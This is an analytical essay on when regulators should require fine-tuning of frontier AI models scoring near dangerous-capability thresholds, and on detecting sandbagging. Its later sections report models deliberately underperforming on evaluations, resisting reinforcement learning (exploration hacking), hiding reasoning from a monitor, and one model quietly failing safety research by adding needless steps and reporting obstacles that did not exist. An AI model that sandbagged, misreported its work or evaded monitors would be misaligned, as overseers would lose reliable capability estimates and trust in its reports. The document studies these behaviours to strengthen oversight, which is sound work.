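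More ambitious training might not help as much. A copy might learn to check its estimates and question a bad plan. Teaching it to have original ideas about new weapons would be much harder, because there are few examples to learn from and no quick way to grade the attempts. Anthropic found that better prompts and software reduced some weaknesses, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

The card's biology and chemistry section does not mention a copy of the model trained for the dangerous tasks. Public evidence of such a test is also hard to find in other system cards from late 2026. In November, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the placement but complained that nobody outside the company knows how much higher the score would have to be to change it.

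OpenAI handled a close result differently with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier for cyberattacks. It tightened security, paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, and kept testing. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical.

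OpenAI's account of this assessment mentions benchmarks and expert testing but no fine-tuned copy of the model. The assessment did not need one, because a single working attack on a hardened system shows that the model is capable of it. Even a hundred failed attempts would not rule out that capability, so fine-tuning matters most when a developer wants to keep a model in the lower tier.

### A simple rule for requiring fine-tuning

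A regulator could base a near-threshold trigger on expected costs and benefits. It would require a fine-tuning test when:

probability that the tuned score crosses the threshold × harm avoided > cost of the test

"Harm avoided" is the average harm that would follow if the model were above the threshold but its developer put it in the lower tier. The regulator has to express it in the same units as the cost. If errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve of basic statistics, the probability is:

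1 − Φ((threshold − untuned score − expected gain) ÷ standard deviation)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The standard deviation combines the uncertainty in the untuned score with the uncertainty in how much fine-tuning will add.

In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 70, fine-tuning adds 5 points on average, the combined standard deviation is 5, and the harm is 20 times the cost of the test. A model that scores 64 without fine-tuning is expected to reach 69 with it and has about a 42% chance of crossing 70. Since 0.42 × 20 is 8.4, the test is worth more than eight times its cost. A model that scores 50 has only about a 0.1% chance of crossing, so the test is not worthwhile. The test breaks even at a score of about 57, where the chance of crossing is 1 in 20.

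The break-even score depends on numbers that people could reasonably dispute:

| Change to the example | Break-even score |
|---|---|
| No change | 57 |
| Expected gain of 10 points | 52 |
| Standard deviation of 10 points | 49 |
| Harm 100 times the cost | 53 |
| Harm 5 times the cost | 61 |

Making the harm five times larger moves the line by only about 3 points, while doubling the uncertainty moves it by 8. A regulator therefore needs a good idea of how much scores vary, but doesn't need a very precise estimate of the harm from a misused model.

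Short tests add a lot of uncertainty. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and for a model that gets half of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 4.8 percentage points. For a test with 33 questions, it is almost 9. A developer that runs short tests would have to fine-tune more often under this rule, which gives it a good reason to use longer ones.

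Anthropic's zone for additional evaluation of Opus 4 was wider than the example suggests. With a threshold of 80% on the virology tasks and the example's other invented numbers unchanged, the break-even score would be about 67%, but Anthropic's zone began at 50%. That lower start would correspond to a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is plausible for tests that each consist of one long task.

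The rule also differs from Anthropic's rule at the time for repeating assessments, which depended on how much a model had changed, not on how close it was to a threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that Opus 4.1 had not changed enough from Opus 4 to need new tests, though Anthropic ran some voluntarily. A trigger based on change is useful for a model far from any threshold, but a model one point below a threshold can cross it with a much smaller improvement.

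A model can also score close to the threshold on one test and far from it on another. After OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and gave it a browser, it scored 75.4% on a test of practical know-how, where the experts' consensus score was 80%. With the invented gain and standard deviation, its chance of crossing that line would have been about 53%. On ProtocolQA, where it scored 25.6% against a baseline of 54%, the chance would have been close to zero. When Wallace and colleagues trained the model in biology, it crossed neither line. A rule that required fine-tuning only when every score was close would almost never apply, but one that required it when any score was close would apply to most leading models. The regulator would have to identify which tests keep a model out of a higher tier, as ProtocolQA did for gpt-oss.

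### Where the expected gain would come from

The five-point gain in the example is the hardest number to replace with a real one. Early results include far larger gains, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 66-point jump on software flaws, but that jump came from a better scaffold rather than fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart, who cite the case, add that even on tests without such sudden jumps, scores often rise steadily while the model stays the same.

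The gains in the 2025 gpt-oss results are smaller. Specialist biology training added about 2 points on average, and hacking training made no clear difference. If the gain in the example is 2 points, the break-even score rises from 57 to 60. A specialised model can even do worse, as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did in virology.

No comparable figures are public for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight reports from an older model's attempts at the RNA task, with their scores, and asked it to improve on them. It did better on every measure. A model that learns this well from examples in its prompt might also learn well from training on them. But Anthropic also allowed 24 hours and two million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), instead of two hours and one million, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement.

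A developer's previous model is probably the best guide to how much fine-tuning would raise a new model's score, if the two were trained in similar ways. If the developer fine-tuned the previous model for the same test, it can use the gain it measured then. It should allow for more uncertainty if the new model has had much less reinforcement learning or was trained on data that left out the relevant biology. The Code's safety margin requires a similar estimate, so the developer could use the same measurements for both.

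For a first model, the developer could run a short pilot, training a copy with, say, a tenth of the planned budget. If the score rises by 4 points with no sign of levelling off, an expected gain of 5 would be too low. If the score doesn't move, the developer has some evidence for a smaller figure, although reinforcement learning can produce a sudden gain after a long flat period.

The AI Office could also collect untuned and tuned scores from many developers and publish averages for each field. It would need some results from models that scored well below a threshold, because with data only from models near the threshold, it could easily miss a kind of model that improves much more than usual with fine-tuning.

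The normal distribution has a similar weakness because it makes very large gains almost impossible. In the example, a 66-point gain like GPT-4 Turbo's would be more than 12 standard deviations above the average. But most fine-tuning runs may add little while a few add a great deal, and a rule based on the average would miss those few. One protection that takes few resources is to fine-tune a small random sample of models that score far below the threshold. Another is to require basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools before applying the rule, since a model that fails because it lacks these skills is the most likely to make a large gain.

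### What a test would cost

Developers have published little about the cost of fine-tuning tests, but prices from 2026 allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer trains a copy on tasks like Anthropic's RNA test and needs 1,000 practice attempts, each using one million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, the attempts would cost between $8,000 and $40,000.

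Failed runs and weight updates would add to this cost, and a large training run could need many times more attempts. But a developer pays less than the list price to use its own model, and even $400,000 would be small compared with the cost of building a leading model.

People and time are likely to cost more. Three specialists working for the Code's 20 business days would spend 60 working days on the test. Participants in the Opus 4 trial could have spent about as much time in total, with three groups of up to ten people working for two days. Companies already pay for human tests of this size, so the labour alone is not a convincing reason to refuse. But if the test delays a launch by a month, the lost sales could easily exceed all the other costs combined. A developer can avoid much of this delay by starting on a near-final version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

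The developer also has to protect the more dangerous copy from theft and delete it when the work is finished. For a model that may be near the top tier in biology, this burden is a better objection to task-specific training than the cost of computing.

### Tests of autonomous work

Fine-tuning is less common, for good reason, in tests of autonomous work, such as whether a model could carry out AI research by itself. A multiple-choice question takes seconds, but a research task can take hours or days. If each attempt takes a day, 1,000 practice attempts take 1,000 days of machine time, and the developer has to pay for all of it even if the attempts run in parallel.

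The training signal is expensive too. In a hacking puzzle, a program can check whether the model found the hidden text, but to judge a research project, an expert may have to read the code, repeat the experiment and decide whether the result matters. An automatic grader would be cheaper and quicker, but reinforcement learning would reward the model for whatever the grader scores highly, so the score might improve without any improvement in the research.

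Developers have also trained their leading models extensively for this kind of work, because they sell them as coding agents that need to plan well, use tools and recover from mistakes. Another few weeks of training may therefore add little, and the gpt-oss hacking tests are consistent with this. Better tools, more time or several copies working together may add more than further training. Barnett and Thiergart expected in 2024 that models trained as agents might come to depend less on scaffolds, but they called the prediction very uncertain.

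A developer may also have no useful score to compare with a threshold. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines. It based its decision mainly on how the model performed in employees' daily work, along with a general index of ability and internal measures of research speed. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

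That last threshold may now be close. thezvi reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for an internal model, not Mythos 5.2, and thezvi objected strongly to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. Training a copy on research tasks would not settle the disagreement, and better records of what the company's researchers get done with and without AI would help much more.

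The near-threshold rule is therefore best suited to biology and cybersecurity, where tests are short enough to repeat and programs can often grade them. For autonomous work, a regulator could ask for similar extra effort when a result is close to the threshold, but let the developer choose between better tools, longer attempts and studies of real use. Fine-tuning would still make sense for individual skills with clear answers, such as finding a bug in training code. If a model may be failing on purpose, fine-tuning would aim to stop it from holding back rather than to teach it research.

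### Accepting the higher tier instead

The main alternative to a fine-tuning requirement is for the developer to treat a model that might be above the threshold as if it were. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy let it apply a stricter standard than it was sure it needed, and that acting early let it practise running the protections. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for accepting the High classification without definitive evidence.

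This has advantages over more testing. Users of a closed model get the protection immediately, and nobody has to create a more dangerous copy. It also avoids a long argument about whether a score of 69 is really different from 71. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was the first time OpenAI called a system safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. If the safeguards work, poor elicitation does less damage.

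In the earlier example, suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost twice as much as the fine-tuning test. If the model has more than a 50% chance of being above the threshold, accepting the higher tier has a lower expected cost than testing. With the invented numbers, that happens at scores above 65. Between 57 and 65, testing is the better choice, and below 57 the developer can stay in the lower tier without a test. If the safeguards are much more expensive, testing is worthwhile all the way up to the threshold.

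Those burdens can be considerable. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the widely available version of Mythos 5.1, block some harmless cybersecurity work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to its most advanced abilities. Biologists and security researchers can also lose access to a useful model, and a developer may not count that loss when it decides whether a test is worth the money.

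A developer that accepts a tier must still determine whether the model belongs in the next one. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections in 2025, it still had to show that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4, and did so fairly easily. A year later, Mythos 5 was close to the threshold for novel weapons, and the company had to rely on a much less certain judgement. If a developer accepts each tier without improving its tests, it may reach the highest tier with no reliable way to tell whether a model belongs there. Accepting a higher tier also works poorly for open-weight models, because the usual safeguards don't remain in place once someone downloads the weights.

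Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 broader biology safeguards than weaker models but did not place them in CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that many real decisions now fall between the main thresholds, and proposes formal warning levels there. This would be better than leaving each company to choose its own extra measures. Partial safeguards are a sensible precaution, but they are not equivalent to accepting the tier, because the developer decides which protections to include.

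Anthropic took a similar approach to autonomous research. In February 2026, it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for AI research but admitted that ruling out the higher tier was becoming harder and more subjective than it wanted. It also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which was close to what the higher tier would have required. The report was more useful than another test score would have been because it addressed the danger directly.

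A regulator could let a developer skip the near-threshold test if the developer applied every safeguard of the higher tier and had good evidence that the model was below the tier above that. The developer would have to run the test before removing those safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections on Opus 4 if further evaluation showed the model was below the threshold, so the exemption would fit a decision that companies already expect to make.

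### Thresholds without a number

The rule needs a defined threshold, and developers often do not publish one. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that some of its biology thresholds and results were too sensitive to disclose, and METR complained that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High. Secrecy is the easier part of the problem to solve, because a developer could give its thresholds to the AI Office in confidence before testing begins, and the office could check later that they had not changed.

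Holistic decisions are harder. Opus 4 passed the level of concern on some tests and was far below it on others. Mythos 5.1 passed several lines that Anthropic calls "notable" but remained below CB-2, because the company treats passing those tests as necessary but not sufficient. Such a model has no single score of 64 or 50. Forcing the developer to choose one could make the decision worse, because the developer would have to ignore evidence from experts who had used the model.

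It would be better to trigger the test based on facts that the developer can't easily reword than on whether it reports uncertainty. For example, the test could apply when a model has passed most of the automated tests for a tier and its developer is relying on human judgement to keep it below that tier. The developer would then have to improve the version that the human testers use, including by fine-tuning if that version refuses or performs worse than the release model. Triggering the test whenever a developer reports that it "cannot rule out" a tier or is uncertain about its decision would cover both Opus 4 and Mythos 5. But it would penalize developers for admitting uncertainty, and they would soon learn to write that they were confident.

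A close result sometimes calls for a better test rather than fine-tuning. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for a higher tier on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Fine-tuning could have raised the score, but it would not have made the test a better measure of influence on real people.

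### The incentive to score just below the line

A fixed margin would also encourage gaming. If every model above 57 needs a fine-tuning test, a developer has a reason to score 56. It could use fewer attempts, a slightly worse scaffold or an early version of the model, and each choice might look reasonable by itself. It could also change the test. When OpenAI replaced some of its hacking puzzles in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower than on the old set. OpenAI had good reasons, including that some old puzzles were trivial, and it retested o3 and o4-mini for comparison. But if a threshold based on the old puzzles had stayed in place, every model would have looked safer without having changed.

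A regulator can reduce the incentive by requiring the untuned test to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, suitable tools, and the same number of attempts for each model. It can also apply the rule to the upper end of the score's likely range instead of the average. A developer that runs a small or careless test would then get a wider range and be more likely to need fine-tuning.

The regulator could also use a lottery instead of a sharp line. A model that scored 64 might always need the test, one that scored 57 might have a one-in-five chance of needing it, and one that scored 45 a one-in-fifty chance. A developer would then gain very little by losing a single point through weak testing. Occasionally testing low-scoring models would also supply the measurements of unexpected gains that the rule needs. Developers would find a lottery harder to plan for, so the regulator would have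 to draw the result early enough for them to run the test before launch.

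## Suspected sandbagging and the experiments on hidden capabilities

A rule based on closeness to a threshold works only if the model is trying its best and any points it loses are due to chance or weak testing. A sandbagging model can lose as many points as it needs to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for weapons, fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when the company told it to underperform. In the earlier example, the threshold is 70 and models that score above 57 must take a fine-tuning test. A model that could score 72 but held back by the same 16 points would score 56, and the rule would excuse it from the test most likely to expose it.

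Sandbagging can make a low score much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous. Safe models always score low, and dangerous models that try their best score low 5% of the time because of poor testing. After a low score, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 1%. If a tenth of the dangerous models sandbag successfully, it falls only to about 3.5%. If all of them do, it stays at 20%, so the developer learns nothing from the test. Suspected sandbagging therefore needs its own trigger for required fine-tuning, however low the score is.

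A model can have hidden abilities without intending to hide them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse can also hide an ability, if the model starts giving subtly bad answers instead of refusing openly. And a dishonest developer could train a model to fail an official test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

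### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Known cases of sandbagging are rare, so researchers create them deliberately. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced a design that later experiments followed. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. They then fine-tuned these "password-locked" models without the password. Because the password reveals a model's full ability, they could measure how much of it the fine-tuning recovered.

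For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a page of code. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning fell well short no matter how many examples the researchers used. The model probably couldn't imitate the reference answers closely enough.

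Training on one group of problems also restored performance on other groups, and even on abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. When they had only poor examples but could grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided that the examples it started from were not too poor.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and a second type made with a technique called circuit breaking. On one coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues summarise the study as finding that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

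A November 2026 study of the same locked models was much less favourable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for a more precise method in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. Attention heads are small components of a model that move information between parts of a text. The researchers gave four models 400 MMLU questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and grouped heads that were active in similar ways. In all four models, heads had weaker links to the rest of their group during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered some of the suppressed ability and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

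They also used correct examples to train small adjustments to those heads alone, and compared this with other methods. The table gives the locked models' accuracy in percent. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of a Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
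| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training only the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than putting five examples in the prompt, probably because there were too few examples for stable training. On the password-locked base version, results from training the whole model varied by about 17 points across five runs. Fine-tuning did better on models that the researchers had only told to sandbag. It raised one Mistral model's WMDP score from about 25% to 59%, close to the 61% from training selected heads.

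A single unsuccessful fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding capabilities. A regulator could ask for several runs and a comparison with good prompting, which takes very few resources. Head-based methods are promising but less proven. They depend on a contrast between honest and dishonest answers, and a model sandbagging for its own reasons might ignore the instruction to answer honestly.

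### Identifying sandbaggers without knowing the answer

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game in which the testers weren't told. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher on some test when given a password. The team could also give any model odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the testers.

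The testing team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. The team then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models on up to 16 correct examples written by Claude Opus 4.1. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing.

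Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But some normal models improved too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

False alarms matter less for a tier decision than they did in the game. A developer mainly needs to know how capable its model is, and a model can hardly learn virology from one example. If a score rises sharply after so little training, the developer should use the higher score, whether the cause was sandbagging or confusion about the answer format.

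The sandbagging persisted both when the models were trained not to refuse and when they were trained on tests where they were already doing their best. The second result is an experimental example of the problem Redwood Research described, in which a model holds back only on tasks outside its training. In the password-lock study, unlocking had spread easily from one group of problems to another, but the later team had deliberately trained its models to sandbag selectively.

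Regulators who copy rules from developers' frameworks may therefore miss sandbagging. The basic fine-tuning that Anthropic used to require would probably have missed these sandbaggers, as would training on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on examples of the same kind as the test, which would mean setting aside some of the dangerous questions for training and keeping the rest for the final score.

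### Why a real sandbagger may be harder to unlock

Researchers use a short period of training to make a password-locked model underperform, so a little more training may easily undo the effect. Sandbagging that grew out of a model's own goals could be harder to train away. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be easier to find if the model has to think about its strategy in writing.

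Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a tougher test case in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their model looks for flaws in software but reports only the kinds that a weaker model checking its work would usually find too. They also trained it to keep withholding the hard-to-find flaws when someone questions or retrains it. The table gives the percentage of hard-to-find flaws each model reported.

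| What the testers did | Original model | Password-locked model | Model built to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 71.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Had a weaker model question it for ten rounds | 76.5 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Trained it for 64 steps on unrelated conversations | 32.0 | 31.4 | 3.3 |
| Trained it for two steps on a weaker model's answers | 23.5 | 61.4 | 7.8 |

Training made even the original model worse, so nobody could expect the sandbagging models to get back to 71%. Still, the resistant model withheld far more than the password-locked one. Its resistance weakened with further training. It reported 40% of the hard flaws after 512 steps of unrelated training, and its resistance broke down soon after the first two steps on the weaker model's answers. Finke and colleagues did not train it on correct answers to the hard problems, a method that had worked well in the auditing game. Their results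 show that a short, generic training run can fail, but leave open whether a few good examples would have worked.

Fine-tuning also needs good examples, which can be hard to get. An expert or another model can write them for a test with known answers, but there may be nobody who can write them for the hardest tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on examples that were often wrong gave worse results, however many examples they used. When they trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but did not reach their full ability.

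Work from 2026 suggests that examples from weaker models can recover more hidden performance than this. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a locked coding model with 14 billion parameters on the best answers from a model with 4 billion, and about 100 training steps restored the larger model's full performance. Finke and colleagues also cite a study by Ryd and colleagues that used supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's work, then reinforcement learning in which the weaker model graded the attempts. This recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models and of models instructed to sandbag.

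These methods need a person or program that can tell good answers from bad ones. That is easy for code, because a program can run it, fairly easy for laboratory questions with an agreed answer, and very hard for the design of a new weapon. A fine-tuning test for sandbagging is therefore less reliable for tiers that concern novel threats, such as Anthropic's CB-2, than for tiers that concern known ones.

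### Resisting reinforcement learning

When good examples don't exist, reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative, but it depends on what the model chooses to try. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours the better ones:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward in the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so training reinforces none of the attempts. If a model produces a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time. A model that deliberately avoids good answers can prevent them from ever being rewarded, which researchers call exploration hacking.

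Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform and then tried to recover their abilities with reinforcement learning. One model tried to get every multiple-choice biology question wrong. Its accuracy rose from 25%, the level of random guessing, to more than 50%. Another model usually chose the shortest option, and its accuracy did not improve. The shortest option is sometimes correct, but when a model chooses it in every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning has no difference between them to learn from.

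They also built a model that wrote subtly faulty code whenever it saw the name of a software package that evaluators often use. It passed about 20% of the tests when the name appeared and 65% when it didn't, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap. A third model, which had a search tool, searched poorly when biology questions were marked as an evaluation. During reinforcement learning, it improved on the unmarked questions and got worse on the marked ones. Jang and colleagues modelled this experiment on OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss.

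Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because the examples show the model what to do without it having to try first. Training on 2,560 worked examples raised the biology model's accuracy on marked questions from 80% to 98% in ten steps. It is also harder for a model to resist reinforcement learning on tasks that give partial credit, since some attempts will nearly always score slightly better than others. A developer that suspects sandbagging should therefore start with correct examples if it has any, and give partial credit if it has to use reinforcement learning.

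A model's score may stay flat during reinforcement learning because the model lacks the ability or because it resists the training. The extensive earlier training of gpt-oss is a good ordinary explanation for its flat hacking scores. A regulator should expect that kind of explanation before accepting a flat result as proof of low ability.

Released models do not yet seem to resist training on their own initiative. Jang and colleagues gave files about their supposed training to 12 leading models, then tested the models on virology. They classified 18% of the trials as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23% when the files contained the most. The behaviour was rare when they put minimal information directly in the prompt. Many models reasoned about the training but then answered normally. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lack the inclination,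 since they can already work out the strategy.

### Written reasoning as a warning sign

The clearest ground for suspicion is a model that writes about underperforming while it does so. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to preserve its capabilities for a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than o3, and the goals that the testers gave it strongly influenced its behaviour. The result shows that GPT-5 was able to sandbag, but not that it did so on OpenAI's biology tests. If a developer found similar reasoning in a test used for a tier decision, a single clear transcript should be enough to require fine-tuning.

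Clean transcripts are much weaker evidence. In the WMDP experiment, OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to hide its sandbagging from a monitor model that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's when Sol was given the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

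Even an 11% detection rate could be useful if the monitor almost never raised false alarms. A drop of 16 points on 400 questions means about 64 more wrong answers, and the monitor would catch at most seven of them. But if it also wrongly flagged 2% of normal answers, that would add about seven false alarms, and the developer could not tell a sandbagging model from an ordinary one. Astra did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was present, so these figures describe what the model can do when instructed.

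Models can do some tasks with little written reasoning to monitor. In the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to solve a problem. But a model needs little reasoning to deliberately pick a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that monitoring of written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

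### Awareness of being in a test

A model can recognise a test and still do its best. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure. Only oversight gaming could amount to sandbagging, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot establish from the written reasoning alone that awareness of the test caused the behaviour.

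Awareness is now too common to serve as a trigger. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 41% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 51% at the maximum. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, reports more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. A rule that required fine-tuning whenever a model recognised a test would apply to most leading models and would say little about which of them were holding back. (Awareness is more damaging to tests of behaviour. Apollo believed that, with so much of it and so little time for testing, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about how well behaved Astra was.)

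A more useful sign would be a lower score when the model recognises the test. OpenAI made a similar comparison for misconduct in simulated coding work. Across all tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer, so visible awareness of testing did not explain its better record. A developer could compare biology scores in the same way. A score ten points lower on questions where the model mentioned being tested would be a reason to fine-tune it, although unusually hard or artificial questions might also make a model more suspicious and less accurate.

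### Gaps between related tests

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a gap in GPT-6 Astra's performance that the company's monitors had missed, in an account quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that when they gave Astra safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built pairs of closely matched coding tasks, presenting one task in each pair as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform.

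OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams wrote that the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious but avoided refusing openly. A model that quietly gives poor answers to virology questions it treats as dubious will score too low on a capability test, whether or not it is underperforming strategically. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1, which occasionally underperformed on biology tasks.

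Matched pairs of tasks are the best basis for a trigger of this kind, because the two tasks differ only in their apparent purpose. A developer could write one version of a laboratory problem that mentions a dangerous pathogen and another that uses the same techniques on a harmless organism. If the model consistently did worse on the dangerous version, by more than chance would explain, the developer would have to fine-tune it on that version and test it again.

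Differences between unmatched tests are much harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on virology questions where experts average 22%, but only 41% on ProtocolQA, below the 54% expert baseline. Refusals explain a little of the ProtocolQA shortfall. OpenAI's cautious upper estimate counts refusals as correct, which raises the two scores to 63% and 45%, but it doesn't correct for deliberately wrong answers. The tests also differ in format, because the virology test asks the model to select true statements and ProtocolQA requires it to write its own answer. If every such gap were treated as suspicious and triggered fine-tuning, the requirement would apply constantly.

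GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi mentions possible sandbagging but admits that the suspicion comes more from a general worry than from the scores. OpenAI still placed the model at High for biology.

### Signs inside the model

Researchers can also look for sandbagging by training a probe, a simple classifier that recognises a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as the one that accompanies deception. In the auditing game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests and were more useful than reading its answers. But double negatives caused false alarms, and the testing team did not know how much to trust the results.

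Another method is to add small random changes to the weights. This normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the changes have disrupted whatever was causing it to underperform. Jang and colleagues saw a temporary improvement in their coding model, but only when the evaluation cue was present. Niyigaba and colleagues had much less success, recovering little from the password-locked models and almost nothing from the circuit-broken ones.

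Both methods take few enough resources to use on every model, and neither requires training on correct answers to the dangerous questions. A clear positive result would be a good reason to fine-tune, but a negative result should not exempt a developer from any requirement, because some of the sandbagging models in these experiments would have tested negative.

### Waiting for suspicion or testing routinely

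A suspicion-based trigger spares developers from fine-tuning models that give no cause for concern. It also uses evidence that developers already collect, such as transcripts and monitoring results. Today's models sometimes show signs of sandbagging, as GPT-5 did in Apollo's tests. A rule that ignored such evidence because the model had scored far below a threshold would be hard to defend.

If regulators required fine-tuning only when sandbagging was suspected, the rule would fail in the most dangerous case. A model that is good at sandbagging is probably also good at hiding the signs, so the rule would mostly catch careless or less capable models. It would also miss a developer that trained its model to cheat, because that developer would not report a suspicion.

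A suspicion-based rule would create poor incentives even for an honest company. OpenAI found the gap in Astra's safety research because its staff noticed something odd and built a special test, and it then published the result. Under such a rule, that work would bring OpenAI an extra obligation that a competitor that never looked would avoid. Developers could respond by monitoring less, keeping fewer transcripts or describing strange results as ordinary mistakes.

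A regulator could instead choose models at random. If it selected one in five, a skilled sandbagger would have the same 20% chance of selection as a clumsy one. The regulator would therefore test more sandbaggers this way than by waiting for signs if fewer than one in five showed any. If the same fault persisted through five consecutive models from one developer, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But random selection would leave four out of five models untested, and a developer could release a dangerous one before it was selected.

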